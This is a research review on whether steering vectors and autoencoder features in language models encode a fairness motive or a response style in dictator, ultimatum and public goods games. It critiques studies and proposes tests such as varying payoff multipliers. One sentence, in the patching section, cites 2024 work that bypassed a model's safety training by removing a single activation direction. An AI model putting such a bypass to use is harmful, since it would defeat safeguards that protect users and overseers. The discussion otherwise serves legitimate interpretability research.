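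Boosting a feature can also put the model into a state that ordinary text wouldn't produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common techniques produced such states, including passing activations through a sparse autoencoder. Some are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others can activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs and still yield the answer the researcher expected. Fan and colleagues compared the boosted model with one that bypassed the autoencoder. If steering replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, as their formula implies, some of the change in behaviour could come from what the reconstruction lost. Running the game with the autoencoder in place and the boost set to zero would have measured that effect.

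It is unclear how often hidden pathways matter in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) altered four language models by planting pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. For an intervention trained to produce a particular pronoun, 81% to 100% of successes came mainly through the planted pathways. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units working outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% for one specially restricted intervention in Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task. Fan and colleagues didn't train their feature to produce acceptances, so hidden pathways are presumably less of a danger for it than for interventions tuned to an outcome.

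Switching off the altruism feature would test its role more directly. If the model's threshold stayed at about 30 tokens in ordinary play, and the persona still lowered it to 10, then boosting the feature could change the model's choice, but the model would not usually rely on the feature to make it. In this game, Fan and colleagues boosted the feature but did not switch it off. Repeating their set-up is now harder because Goodfire retired the interface for its autoencoder in February 2026.

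## Emotion vectors and game wording as other causes of giving

The five studies built or chose vectors with some connection to giving, such as a contrast between generous and selfish prompts. When steering raised the gift, the concept behind the vector was a plausible cause, but there may be others. Models also change how they treat another player when researchers alter something unrelated to fairness, such as the mood of the text or the names of the options.

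### Sadness and the dictator game

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether emotions shift models' decisions as they shift people's. They induced each emotion in two ways. The first was priming, in which they told the model to pretend to feel an emotion such as sadness, usually alongside samples of text expressing that emotion. They set the intensity with a word such as "highly".

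Second, they steered the model with an emotion vector. They used a probe on the model's activations for texts from GoEmotions, a dataset labelled by emotion, to find a direction separating emotional texts from neutral ones, then scaled this vector to length 1. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, steering worked best at layers 25 and 26 with coefficients from 20 to 40. The labels used to find the vector are unrelated to money, a second player or unequal payoffs.

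The models then played dictator games with pots of 5 to 15 dollars, choosing how much to give from a list of every whole-dollar amount. Sadness raised giving under both methods in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The effects were weaker and less consistent in models that answer without writing out their reasoning.

Tak and colleagues show the size of the increase only in charts, as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. Hedges' g can't be converted into dollars without knowing the spread. It is also hard to compare with human studies, because the models always gave their most probable answer, so their gifts varied only with the pot and the wording. An increase of 5 percentage points is a g of 1 if gifts have a spread of 5 points across prompts, but a g of 0.2 if they have a spread of 25 points across people.

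An increase could also come from rounding. Six of the eleven pots are odd numbers, which can't be split equally in whole dollars. Suppose a model gives 2 of 5 dollars when neutral and 3 when sad, and rounds the same way for all the other odd pots. Its average share would rise by about 6 percentage points, although it gave as close to half as it could in both conditions. Fehr and Schmidt's formula never yields a gift above half, so a switch to rounding up would suggest generosity rather than inequality aversion. Listing the gifts by pot would show whether this happened.

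Strong steering may also impair the model's reasoning. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward fear with a coefficient of 100, the top of their preferred range for that model, its response drifted from a simple question about taking money now or later to which option was worse. As with Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, an impaired model could make arbitrary gifts that look like an increase in giving.

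A model primed with an emotion tends to reason about what someone with that emotion would do, which Tak and colleagues call "thinking about emotion". A steered model's reasoning takes on an emotional tone, which they call "emotional thinking". A primed model may therefore give more because it infers that a sad character would, which is a response style rather than a response to the recipient's payoff.

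### Why more giving doesn't identify a fairness direction

The same models played the responder in ultimatum games, and most rejected unfair offers more often when steered or primed with sadness or disgust. Generosity should reduce rejections, while a fairness motive should increase both giving and rejections of low offers. The sadness vector fits the pattern expected of a fairness motive, although it came from text labelled for sadness.

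Sadness may reduce the weight the model gives its own payoff, since giving and rejecting both cost it money. Or the model may have learned from its training text how sad people behave in these games. Tak and colleagues suggest something like this for the ultimatum game, which researchers have written about extensively.

Some simple geometry shows why an unrelated vector can raise a gift. For small changes,

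change in gift ≈ c × (w · v)

where c is the steering coefficient, v is the steering vector and w records how quickly the gift rises as each activation increases. Any vector with a positive product w · v raises the gift. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, half of all directions meet that condition, though most of them only barely. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with w, in one direction or the other.

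Comparing a proposed fairness vector with random vectors shows whether its effect is unusually large for a vector of that length. But a sadness vector might pass the same test without representing fairness, so a stricter comparison would also include emotion vectors matched for strength.

### Cooperation that depends on a word

Changing the vocabulary can matter as much as adding a vector. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied this in the Prisoner's Dilemma in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. The Prisoner's Dilemma differs from dividing money because both players choose at the same time, each payoff depends on both choices, and when the game is repeated, a player may cooperate in the hope of being repaid. The results therefore don't show what would happen to a dictator's gift.

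Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player nothing. Four models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves, with instructions to maximise their own total payoff. The original prompt named the game and mentioned its Nash equilibrium, the outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone, which here is mutual defection. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the presentation step by step. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the first player cooperated:

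| Version | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No mention of the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Neutral description of the game | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral description, rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models cooperated in at least 89% of rounds when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. When shapes replaced those names, the models cooperated about as often as a player choosing at random. On six other dilemmas with random payoffs and the same neutral names, they cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds.

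One exception is Qwen2.5-72B, which chose the cooperative shape in every round of the renamed game when the models always gave their most probable answer, so the names may not fully explain its behaviour. Llama-3-8B's defection also depended on the game's wording, since its cooperation rose from 2% to 51% when the neutral description replaced the original one.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also estimated which action Llama-3-8B would favour if its computation stopped at each layer. With the original action names, the probability of "Cooperate" rose sharply to 93–95% near the end, then fell to 36–39% at the final layer. When shapes replaced the names, there was no sharp late rise.

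The surge already appeared in the base version of Llama-3-8B, before the instruction tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It peaked near 99% there, and the final layer didn't reverse it. This suggests that the tendency came from the original training text and that tuning restrained it. A cooperative tendency evidently doesn't require training models to please users, which Cook and colleagues suspected makes them generous.

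The base-model result is narrower than the behavioural one because it comes only from the model's internal predictions in the named game. It doesn't show that the base model also loses the tendency when the actions have neutral names. Llama-3-8B is also the only one of the four models that defected in that game after tuning, so the larger models may have developed differently.

### The order of the options

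Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used a measure of social preferences that does involve dividing money, or at least points. It has six questions, each offering nine allocations between the chooser and another participant. The average allocations determine an angle:

angle = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

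Angles between 22.45° and 57.15° count as prosocial, and those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic. Applying the formula to the printed options gives these scores for some simple rules:

| Rule | Average for self | Average for other | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most for oneself, breaking ties in the other's favour | 92.5 | 55.8 | 7.8° |
| Choose the smallest gap | 82.2 | 74.7 | 37.5° |
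| Choose the largest total, breaking near-ties in one's own favour | 84.2 | 75.8 | 37.1° |
| Always choose the first option | 78.3 | 66.7 | 30.5° |
| Always choose the first option, with each list reversed | 81.7 | 58.3 | 14.7° |

The angle is nearly the same for someone who minimises inequality and someone who maximises the total. It can also badly misrepresent a model that ignores the payoffs. A model that always picked the first option would count as prosocial with the original lists and individualistic with the reversed ones.

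Saponara and colleagues tested eight models, including four of OpenAI's closed GPT models. Reversing the lists of options lowered the average score overall, as would be expected if models preferred early options. The scores of Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano also fell, but GPT-5.4's rose. The researchers plot these changes but don't list them in degrees. All the average scores were between about 8° and 37°, so no change can have exceeded roughly 29°.

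They also compared asking each model for its own preferred choice with asking it to predict a participant's choice. Most models changed little, but GPT-5.4 went from self-interested when choosing to prosocial when predicting, at least with the original lists. This is weaker evidence of instability than the order effect, because a selfish person can expect others to be generous without being inconsistent. Reversing a list changes neither the available allocations nor the question, so a model with stable preferences over payoffs should give the same answer.

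Saponara and colleagues conclude that the scores are closer to profiles produced by the task than to stable human-like preferences. The scores also didn't predict how cooperatively the models played another game, although a comparison of only eight models could easily miss a moderate relationship.

### Rewording the dictator game

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request to divide a sum and ran each version ten times per model, for up to 100 usable answers per condition. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, including currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice.

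Most models usually chose an even split. DeepSeek's long system prompt made several of them more generous, while switching between short prompts such as "You are an assistant" generally had little effect. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Both names refer to the same currency, so the payoffs alone can't explain the difference. Einwiller and colleagues plot the distributions but don't state the average difference.

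When Grok, Gemini and Llama didn't split the money evenly, they often gave most of it away. Inequality aversion can't explain those gifts, but generosity or a habit of sounding accommodating could. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to half in nearly every condition, which could reflect either a robust fairness motive or a fixed habit of answering "half".

The size of the stake also matters for some models. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. The other five may have been answering both games similarly, even though the responder can reject the offer in the ultimatum game.

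### People also respond to mood and wording

Sensitivity to context doesn't by itself rule out a fairness motive, because people's giving also depends on context. Tak and colleagues included sadness because experiments had found that sad people divide money more fairly and that unpleasant pictures increase dictators' gifts. The wording of the instructions can also greatly affect how much people give, as in the classroom experiment that presented the task either as distributing money or as an act of generosity.

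In *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, researchers asked two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to report their emotions before deciding whether to punish unfair allocations. The request increased punishment by the models, as it did in an experiment with 142 people. This effect can't show that the models lack a concern for fairness unless it shows the same about people.

Game wording can change how much a dictator gives without changing the dictator's motive. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* describes a dictator who feels psychological discomfort when giving less than the social norm. Suppose each dollar below the norm feels as bad as losing 2 dollars. The dictator then gives exactly the norm, because keeping another dollar gains only 1. If new wording lowers the norm from 50 dollars to 30, the dictator gives 20 dollars less but cares just as much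 about following the norm.

This reply works well for the give-or-take framing in Ma's games and the trading and rent stories that Cook and colleagues used, because those changes can affect what seems fair. It works less well for switching between "BTC" and "Bitcoin" or reversing a list, since neither changes what anyone is owed. Even then, a model could have a fairness motive that competes with a preference for certain words or positions.

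## Do these directions encode a fairness motive or a response style?

Changing the payoffs is a better test than changing the mood or the wording, because a fairness motive, generosity and a habit of answering "half" would then lead the model to give different amounts. The five studies started from different contrasts. *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025), the preprint of his journal article, sorted games by how much the model gave. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) sorted them by whether the model accepted an offer. Cook and colleagues, Sun and Zhang, and Zhang and colleagues compared instructions to behave in different ways.

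| Study | Model | Contrast | Unsteered behaviour | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | Llama-3.1-8B | Gave half or gave nothing | Half or nothing, 32% on average | Ma reports that steering alters how gender relates to giving |
| Cook and colleagues | Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 | "Rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable" | From 0% to 54%, by model | Offers move between zero and half |
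| Sun and Zhang | Qwen 2.5-7B | Altruistic or non-altruistic advice | 15 dollars of 100 | Gift rises to 55 dollars |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | "Generous" or "selfish" | 46.4% | Patching cuts a gift of 49.1% to 30.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Accepted or rejected an offer | Accepts above about 30 tokens of 100 | Threshold moves between 30 and 60 |

Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently in two studies. It gave close to half when Zhang and colleagues asked for only a number, but it gave nothing in about a third of the valid trials in Ma's game. A direction found under one prompt may therefore describe the model only under that prompt.

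The amount a model gives before steering also limits what steering can show. Llama starts at 46.40 dollars, only 3.60 short of an even split, while Qwen starts at 15 dollars, 35 short. Even if both models had the same kind of direction, steering toward giving would look weaker in Llama than in Qwen, and steering toward keeping would look stronger.

The persona prompts that Zhang and colleagues used have the same limit. The word "generous" raised Llama's average gift by only 2.7 percentage points, to 49.1%, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3 points, to 22.1%. The behavioural contrast is therefore mainly between selfish and ordinary play.

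### When a dollar given is worth more or less than a dollar

Suppose each dollar the dictator gives up becomes m dollars for the recipient. A dictator who gives x out of 100 dollars keeps 100 − x, and the recipient gets mx. The payoffs are equal when:

100 − x = mx, or x = 100 / (1 + m)

If m is 4, the equalising gift is 20 dollars and both players end up with 80. If m is 0.25, the gift is 80 dollars and both end up with 20.

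Fehr and Schmidt's formula tells us when an inequality-averse dictator would give that much. While the dictator is ahead, the formula reads:

U = 100 − x − β[100 − (1 + m)x]

Each extra dollar the dictator gives costs them a dollar and narrows the gap by 1 + m, so it changes U by −1 + β(1 + m). Giving is worthwhile only if β is above 1/(1 + m), which is 0.2 when m is 4, 0.5 in the ordinary game and 0.8 when m is 0.25. Once payoffs are equal, each further dollar puts the dictator further behind and lowers U by 1 + α(1 + m). An inequality-averse dictator therefore never gives more than the amount that equalises payoffs.

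Other kinds of player give different amounts:

| Player | m = 4 | m = 1 | m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequality-averse, β = 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequality-averse, β = 0.6 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Inequality-averse, β = 0.9 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Generous, values the other's dollar at 50 cents | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous, with diminishing returns | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Habit of answering "half" | 50 | 50 | 50 |

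The generous player with diminishing returns maximises ln(own payoff) + ln(other's payoff). Since ln(mx) equals ln(m) + ln(x), the multiplier only adds a constant, so this player always gives half. A model that answers 50 at every multiplier could therefore be generous or just repeating a familiar answer, but it isn't following the inequality-aversion formula.

Using several multipliers would also help separate β from noise, which Cook and colleagues couldn't do with their fixed-price game. A dictator who gives the equalising amount when m is 2 but nothing when m is 1 has a β between 0.33 and 0.5.

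Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector from the contrast between "generous" and "selfish" prompts in the ordinary dictator game, and applied it to this game with multipliers of 4 and 0.25. They show the steered gifts as smoothed curves and don't state the averages that could be compared with the equalising gifts of 20 and 80 dollars. They write that steering in the generous direction moved choices toward more prosocial outcomes in each game. They also report similar results for multipliers from 0.1 to 10, although the equalising gift falls from 91 dollars to 9 over that range. They may mean only that steering shifted the gifts in the same direction.

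When m is 4, more giving could be evidence against a fairness motive. If the unsteered model gives 40 dollars, it keeps 60 and the recipient gets 160. Stronger inequality aversion should reduce the gift to 20, whereas generosity could increase it.

Average gifts wouldn't distinguish a fairness motive from a response style either. A model that answers 50 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise gives 20 on average, the equalising amount when m is 4. The probability of answering 20, or very close to it, is more useful. The smaller multiplier is less open to this problem because no mixture of 0 and 50 can average 80.

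Zhang and colleagues do publish the average transfers under steering in their Trust Game, which allow a rough comparison. The game triples each transfer, so if the model expects nothing back, it is a dictator game with m equal to 3, and a transfer of 25 dollars equalises the payoffs. The average transfer was 16.4 dollars without steering, 43.2 with generous steering and 2.8 with selfish steering.

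Inequality aversion can explain the 43.2 dollars only if the model expects some money back. If the other player returns a share r of what they receive, the equalising transfer is 100 / (4 − 6r). This is 43.2 when r is about 0.28, which leaves both players with about 93 dollars. That expectation is plausible, so the result doesn't refute a fairness motive. But a habit of answering "half" explains the result with fewer assumptions, since a model that answered 50 in 86% of cases and 0 in the rest would average 43.

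If Llama doesn't give 20 when m is 4, it could also be because it got the arithmetic wrong. The prompt sets the total at 100 dollars, defines the recipient's amount as 4x and allows only a single integer as the answer, so Llama has to solve 100 − x = 4x without writing anything down. The same model failed to state the final payoffs correctly in 43% of Ma's games. Showing both payoffs beside each option in a menu would remove the arithmetic, and shuffling the options would guard against a preference for the first one.

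### What a responder should refuse

Suppose a generous responder in the ultimatum game values each dollar the proposer keeps at g dollars. Accepting s dollars out of 100 is then worth s + g(100 − s), which is positive for every offer, while rejecting is worth zero. Pure generosity therefore lowers the minimum acceptable offer to the smallest possible offer.

A fairness motive raises the minimum offer a model will accept, but under Fehr and Schmidt's formula that minimum always stays below 50. A model that demands 50, exactly half, doesn't fit the formula. It might instead be enforcing an equal-split norm or just repeating "50".

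Testing one vector in both roles is more revealing than testing it in either:

| If the vector strengthens | Dictator's gift | Responder's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality aversion | Rises, up to 50 | Rises, but stays below 50 |
| Generosity | Rises, possibly past 50 | Falls toward zero |
| Habit of answering "half" | Moves to 50 | Moves to 50 |

The test works only if the model's minimum acceptable offer starts high enough to fall. A self-interested responder accepts any offer, just as a generous one does, so a model whose minimum starts at 1 dollar can't show the effect of added generosity.

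Zhang and colleagues did apply their vector in both roles, asking the responder to state the lowest offer it would accept. Again, they published curves rather than values. In their summary, they report that generous steering made outcomes more prosocial in every game, with higher offers, contributions and investments. They apparently count a higher minimum as prosocial too, though they don't explain in the summary how the term applies to a responder.

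Fan and colleagues interpret acceptance in the opposite way. They labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism", so a lower minimum acceptable offer counts as more altruistic. If a vector raised that minimum from 20 to 40, they would report that the model had become less altruistic, while the other study would report that it had become more prosocial. Both readings are defensible, but only because "prosocial" can mean either refusing an unfair split or letting the other player keep the money.

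When Fan and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B an "altruistic" persona, it accepted offers as low as 10 tokens. This hints that the model takes "altruistic" to mean generous rather than fair, since generosity predicts accepting such low offers and fairness doesn't. But an agreeable persona that tends to say "Accept" would accept them too.

A rise in both the gift and the minimum acceptable offer wouldn't be conclusive either, since the sadness vector in Tak and colleagues' experiments increased both giving and rejections. The two-role test can rule out pure generosity, but it can't identify a fairness motive without results from other games.

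### Changing who starts ahead

In most of these games the recipient starts with nothing or with less than the dictator, so giving half also equalises the payoffs. A small change to Ma's game would separate the two. His dictator began with 40 dollars and the recipient with 20, so a gift of 10 was both half the stake and the equalising amount. If the recipient had begun with 30, the equalising gift would have been 5, while half the stake would still have been 10.

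A stronger version puts the recipient ahead, for example with 140 dollars to the dictator's 100. Any gift then increases the inequality, so an inequality-averse dictator gives nothing. If the rules allow taking, a dictator with a β above 0.5 takes 20 dollars, leaving both with 120, while a self-interested one takes as much as possible. A model that still gives 50 dollars is either very generous or ignoring the payoffs.

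Varying the recipient's starting money can separate a fixed habit of answering "half" from a concern about payoffs. The generous player with diminishing returns gives nothing to someone who starts with 140 dollars, whereas the habit still produces 50. Varying the multiplier can't separate these two, because this player gives half at every multiplier, but it can separate this form of generosity from inequality aversion.

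Another approach would be to remove the model's own payoff by having it divide 100 dollars between two strangers, one of whom already has 60. A model motivated by equality, regardless of who is ahead, would give 20 to that stranger and 80 to the other, leaving each with 80. A model that habitually splits evenly would give each 50, leaving them with 110 and 50. A vector that only changes how much the model keeps for itself should have no effect here.

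Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes no prediction for this game, because it only compares the model's own payoff with each stranger's. If the model receives nothing, it is behind the strangers by the same total amount however it divides the money. The test would therefore examine a broader fairness motive that includes concern about inequality between other people.

The public goods game that Zhang and colleagues used could provide a similar test with one added sentence. Each of four players has 20 dollars, and everyone receives half of the total that the four contribute. A dollar contributed costs the contributor 50 cents and gives the other three players 50 cents each. The prompt doesn't tell the model what the others do. If it did, the predictions would separate:

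| Contribution by each of the others | Inequality-averse, β above 0.5 | Generous, values others' dollars at more than 33 cents | Habit of answering "half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

None of the five studies reports steering a model in a game where the recipient starts with more money, in a division between two strangers, or in a public goods game with known contributions. These experiments could use the existing vectors and would need only new prompts.

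### Patching, removal and comparison directions

Zhang and colleagues made the most selective intervention, patching features from the "selfish" run into the "generous" one. Their candidates were 2,048 sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed between the two kinds of prompt. To see which ones mattered, they first sorted them by how often each was active on questions unrelated to giving.

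They called features "System 2" if they were relatively more active on arithmetic and reasoning questions. Features that were relatively more active on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, became "System 1". The names come from the distinction in psychology between deliberate and intuitive thinking. Replacing each group had the following effect on the average gift:

| Features replaced | Average gift | Change in points |
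|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | |
| All 2,048 candidates | 30.5% | −18.6 |
| The 655 System 1 and System 2 features | 30.3% | −18.8 |
| The 328 System 2 features | 38.8% | −10.3 |
| The 327 System 1 features | 48.1% | −1.0 |
| 327 random unclassified candidates | 48.6% | −0.5 |

The selfish prompt itself produced an average gift of 22.1%, 27 points below the generous prompt. Replacing all the candidate features therefore reproduced about 69% of the effect of changing the word, although they are a tiny fraction of the autoencoder's features. Replacing the System 2 features also had a far larger effect than replacing a random set of nearly the same size.

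That comparison matches the number of features but not how far the replacement moves the activations. Some candidates may have nearly the same value under both prompts, so replacing them changes little. A closer control would choose other features whose replacement changes the residual stream by the same amount.

The effects of the two groups of features also don't add up. Replacing System 1 features lowered the gift by 1 point and replacing System 2 features lowered it by 10.3, but replacing both lowered it by 18.8. This makes it hard to assign a fixed share of the gift to each group. The researchers note that they haven't fully characterised how the features interact.

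Replacing "strategy" features, which promote words such as "zero" or "split", shifted the gifts substantially, while replacing "sentiment" features, which promote words such as "sorry" or "happy", had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the gifts don't depend on a general tone of warmth.

However, the way features were grouped biases the comparison. Any feature whose ten most promoted words included both a strategy word and a sentiment word went into the strategy group, so the sentiment group contains only features without any strategy word. The comparison also leaves out other aspects of style. A direction for formality, deference or the manner of a helpful assistant would be a useful further control, as would vectors for emotions such as sadness.

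The model had to output only an integer, and the researchers read the gift from its next-word probabilities, so the effect couldn't have passed through a written explanation. That was still possible in Sun and Zhang's experiment. But requiring a number-only answer doesn't rule out a direct association between the prompt and the number.

To learn whether the model relies on a direction when no one intervenes, researchers would have to remove it:

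h' = h − (h · v)v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, and the subtraction leaves the state with no component along v. If a neutral Llama still gave about 46% after this change, the direction wouldn't be what normally produces the gift. A smaller gift would be more informative if the model could still state the payoffs and answer ordinary questions.

Fan and colleagues mention 2024 work in which researchers reliably bypassed a model's safety training by removing a single direction. None of the five studies reports removing a direction to see whether giving changes in ordinary play. Steering with a negative coefficient isn't a substitute, because it subtracts a fixed amount whether or not the direction was active, and may make the model quite selfish. Setting the component along the direction to its average over unrelated prompts would probably be safer than setting it to zero, since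 zero may be an unusual value.

### From a direction to a motive

A single direction may be a poor way to represent a concern about inequality. Suppose the possible outcomes are (80, 20), (50, 50) and (20, 80), with the model's payoff first. The model's payoff minus the other player's is 60, 0 and −60, so a direction that tracks this difference puts the equal split in the middle. Inequality depends only on the size of the difference, which is 60, 0 and 60, so a direction that tracks inequality has to put the two unequal outcomes together.

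No weighted sum of the two payoffs can distinguish equal splits from unequal ones regardless of who gets more. If the sum is the same for (80, 20) and (20, 80), it weights both payoffs equally, so it is also the same for (50, 50). A network can compute the size of the gap nonlinearly and store the result along a direction, but a probe finds that direction only if its training examples include unequal splits favoring each side. Otherwise, the probe can score perfectly by tracking who is ahead.

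In the responder experiment, offers of 30 and 70 tokens both leave a gap of 40 between the two payoffs, but an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B is close to its acceptance threshold at 30 and accepts 70. A probe that predicts acceptance therefore can't be measuring how unequal the outcome is. A simple check for any proposed fairness probe would be to swap the two payoffs and see whether the score stays the same.

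Fehr and Schmidt's formula uses β for aversion to being ahead and α for aversion to being behind. A vector built from dictator games might strengthen only β. If it also raised the minimum offer the model accepts as a responder in the ultimatum game, that would be notable, because it would connect how the model behaves when it is ahead with how it behaves when it is behind.

The upcoming word may affect the vector from Zhang and colleagues as well as the probe from Fan and colleagues, because both studies recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. Much of the difference between the "generous" and "selfish" states may therefore reflect whether the model is about to write 50 or a smaller number. Adding that difference back would then change the number in any similar prompt, even if the model had no representation of fairness.

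One way to check is to steer the model in a game with a 20-dollar pot and measure the probability of the impossible answer "50". Zhang and colleagues' method for the dictator game would hide this error, because it discards invalid transfers and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Reporting the discarded probability would be easy and informative.

Azizi and colleagues found that steering vectors built from mean differences moved behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, so giving can rise on average while falling on some prompts. Researchers should therefore report the share of prompts that moved as predicted. *Benevolent Dictators?* has a suitable design for this because its experiments used several neutral versions of every request.

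Given Sadeghi and Becker's results, it would be the opposite error to conclude too much from a failure to steer along one fairness probe. A convincing negative result would need to include building the vector in several ways, and removing the vector as well as adding it.

Very strong steering can make the multiplier test misleading. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that, under such steering, the next-word probabilities stop depending on the prompt. The model would then give the same answer whether m is 4 or 0.25, and would appear to have a fixed habit even if it had responded to the payoffs before. The test therefore has to use coefficients at which the model can still describe the game correctly.

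The slope of the gift against the equalising gift, calculated at each steering coefficient, would be a useful summary. For multipliers between 0.25 and 4, an inequality-averse player with a β above 0.8 has a slope of 1 because they give exactly the equalising amount, while a player who always answers 50 has a slope of 0. A vector that raised the average gift but left the slope at 0 would make the model give more without making it more responsive to inequality.

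Patching also combines values from two runs into a state that no prompt would produce, which could activate the unused pathways that Grant and colleagues describe. Liu and Chen found such effects mostly rare in unaltered models, so this seems less of a concern for Llama than the possibility that the features simply promote the answer.

### The case for a shared motive

The best argument for a shared motive is that vectors from several unrelated sources change behaviour in the same way. Cook and colleagues changed offers in the dictator game using a contrast between prompts about currency trading, and Sun and Zhang did so using a contrast drawn from moral dilemmas, so neither vector is likely to encode only the vocabulary of its source texts.

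Zhang and colleagues also found that their vector, built from one dictator game, transfers to other games. Applied unchanged to the ultimatum, public goods and trust games, it again moved choices toward giving or keeping. In several of these games the amount handed over also depends on what the model expects from others, so the vector's influence extends beyond the simplest kind of gift.

The method of selecting features makes it less likely that they merely track a particular number, such as "50", or a particular adjective. To be selected, a feature had to respond in the same direction in nine pairs of prompts. Three of these pairs used pots of 20, 70 and 128 dollars, for which half is 10, 35 and 64. Others replaced "generous" with "prosocial" or "selfish" with "egoistic", and one described the amount as a payment that the other player receives.

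Finally, to test whether the vector simply changes numbers, they applied it to three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have tempting wrong answers. One asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost 12 dollars together and the bat costs 10 dollars more than the ball. The answer is 1 dollar, but many people say 2. Steering had a negligible effect on all three puzzles, so it doesn't force a particular number into every reply.

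These results are hard to explain if the vector is noise or a general tendency to choose large numbers. They are what we would expect if Llama had an internal variable for how much to give others and used it across different games. Such a variable could equally well be part of a fairness motive or of generosity.

### The case for a style or persona

The features that mattered most in the patching experiment also promote words that are very close to the answer. For example, Zhang and colleagues list a feature at layer 23 that mainly promotes "split" and "50", and one at layer 28 that mainly promotes "zero" and "0". The words by which they identify fairness features include "half", "middle", "40", "50" and "60". If replacing such features changes the gift, this may be partly because they raise or lower the probability of the number the model is about to write.

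The same overlap affects their suggestion that fairness may depend on deliberation. They base it on finding that fairness features mostly belong to System 2, which they defined partly by activity on arithmetic questions. But arithmetic questions often contain words such as "half", "equal" and "divide". One of their sample questions is about a robe that needs two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. A feature for halving a quantity would be active on that question and would also count as a fairness feature in the dictator game. The researchers caution that their labels are descriptive and don't establish human-like cognitive processes.

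The games are also more alike than their names suggest, which makes transfer across them a less demanding test. Most of the prompts ask for a single integer x, the amount the model parts with, and the model keeps the rest. A learned tendency to choose a moderate x rather than a small one would transfer between these prompts without any representation of the other player's payoff.

The puzzles don't test for that tendency, because none of them requires the model to divide anything. The correct answers are 1, 5 and 7, and Llama may favor its usual answers so strongly that modest steering has no effect. A better placebo would use the same wording but have the model divide money with no other person involved.

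Zhang and colleagues ran two tasks of this kind, though not as placebos. In one, the model splits 100 dollars between cash today and an investment that pays 10% more after a year. In the other, it splits the money between a safe asset and a risky one. They describe the steering results as consistent with evidence that people's preferences in different economic domains are correlated, which implies that the vector changed these choices too. Their interpretation is possible, but if the vector changes how much the model invests, it can't represent only a response to unequal payoffs between people, because nobody else gains from a larger investment.

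Knowledge of the research literature could produce many of the same answers. Cook and colleagues warn that a model may act more like an economics student than a simulated agent, but they don't try to separate the two. A vector built from "rationally optimizing" and "fair and equitable" might then select which textbook answer the model gives. Unusual multipliers would help distinguish these possibilities, since published discussions of the dictator game are unlikely to contain the answer when each dollar given becomes 1.50 dollars and a gift of 40 dollars equalises the payoffs.

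According to the persona explanation, steering makes the model play a generous or selfish character and give what that character would typically give. Three of the five studies derived their vectors from instructions that describe a character or a manner of answering, so adding the vector may do roughly what adding the instruction does. This would explain transfer across games, because the model can play the same character in any game. It would also explain why steering could make Qwen's words more forgiving while its choices became less forgiving.

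However, a model can have both a persona and a fairness motive. Suppose that Llama, steered toward "fair", gave 20 dollars when m is 4, 80 when m is 0.25 and nothing to a player who was already ahead. Some internal state would then be responding to the inequality and driving choices that reduce it, which is enough to count as a fairness motive even if the state is part of a persona. But if the motive appeared only when a prompt or a vector evoked that persona, it would do little to explain why the unsteered model gives 46 dollars.
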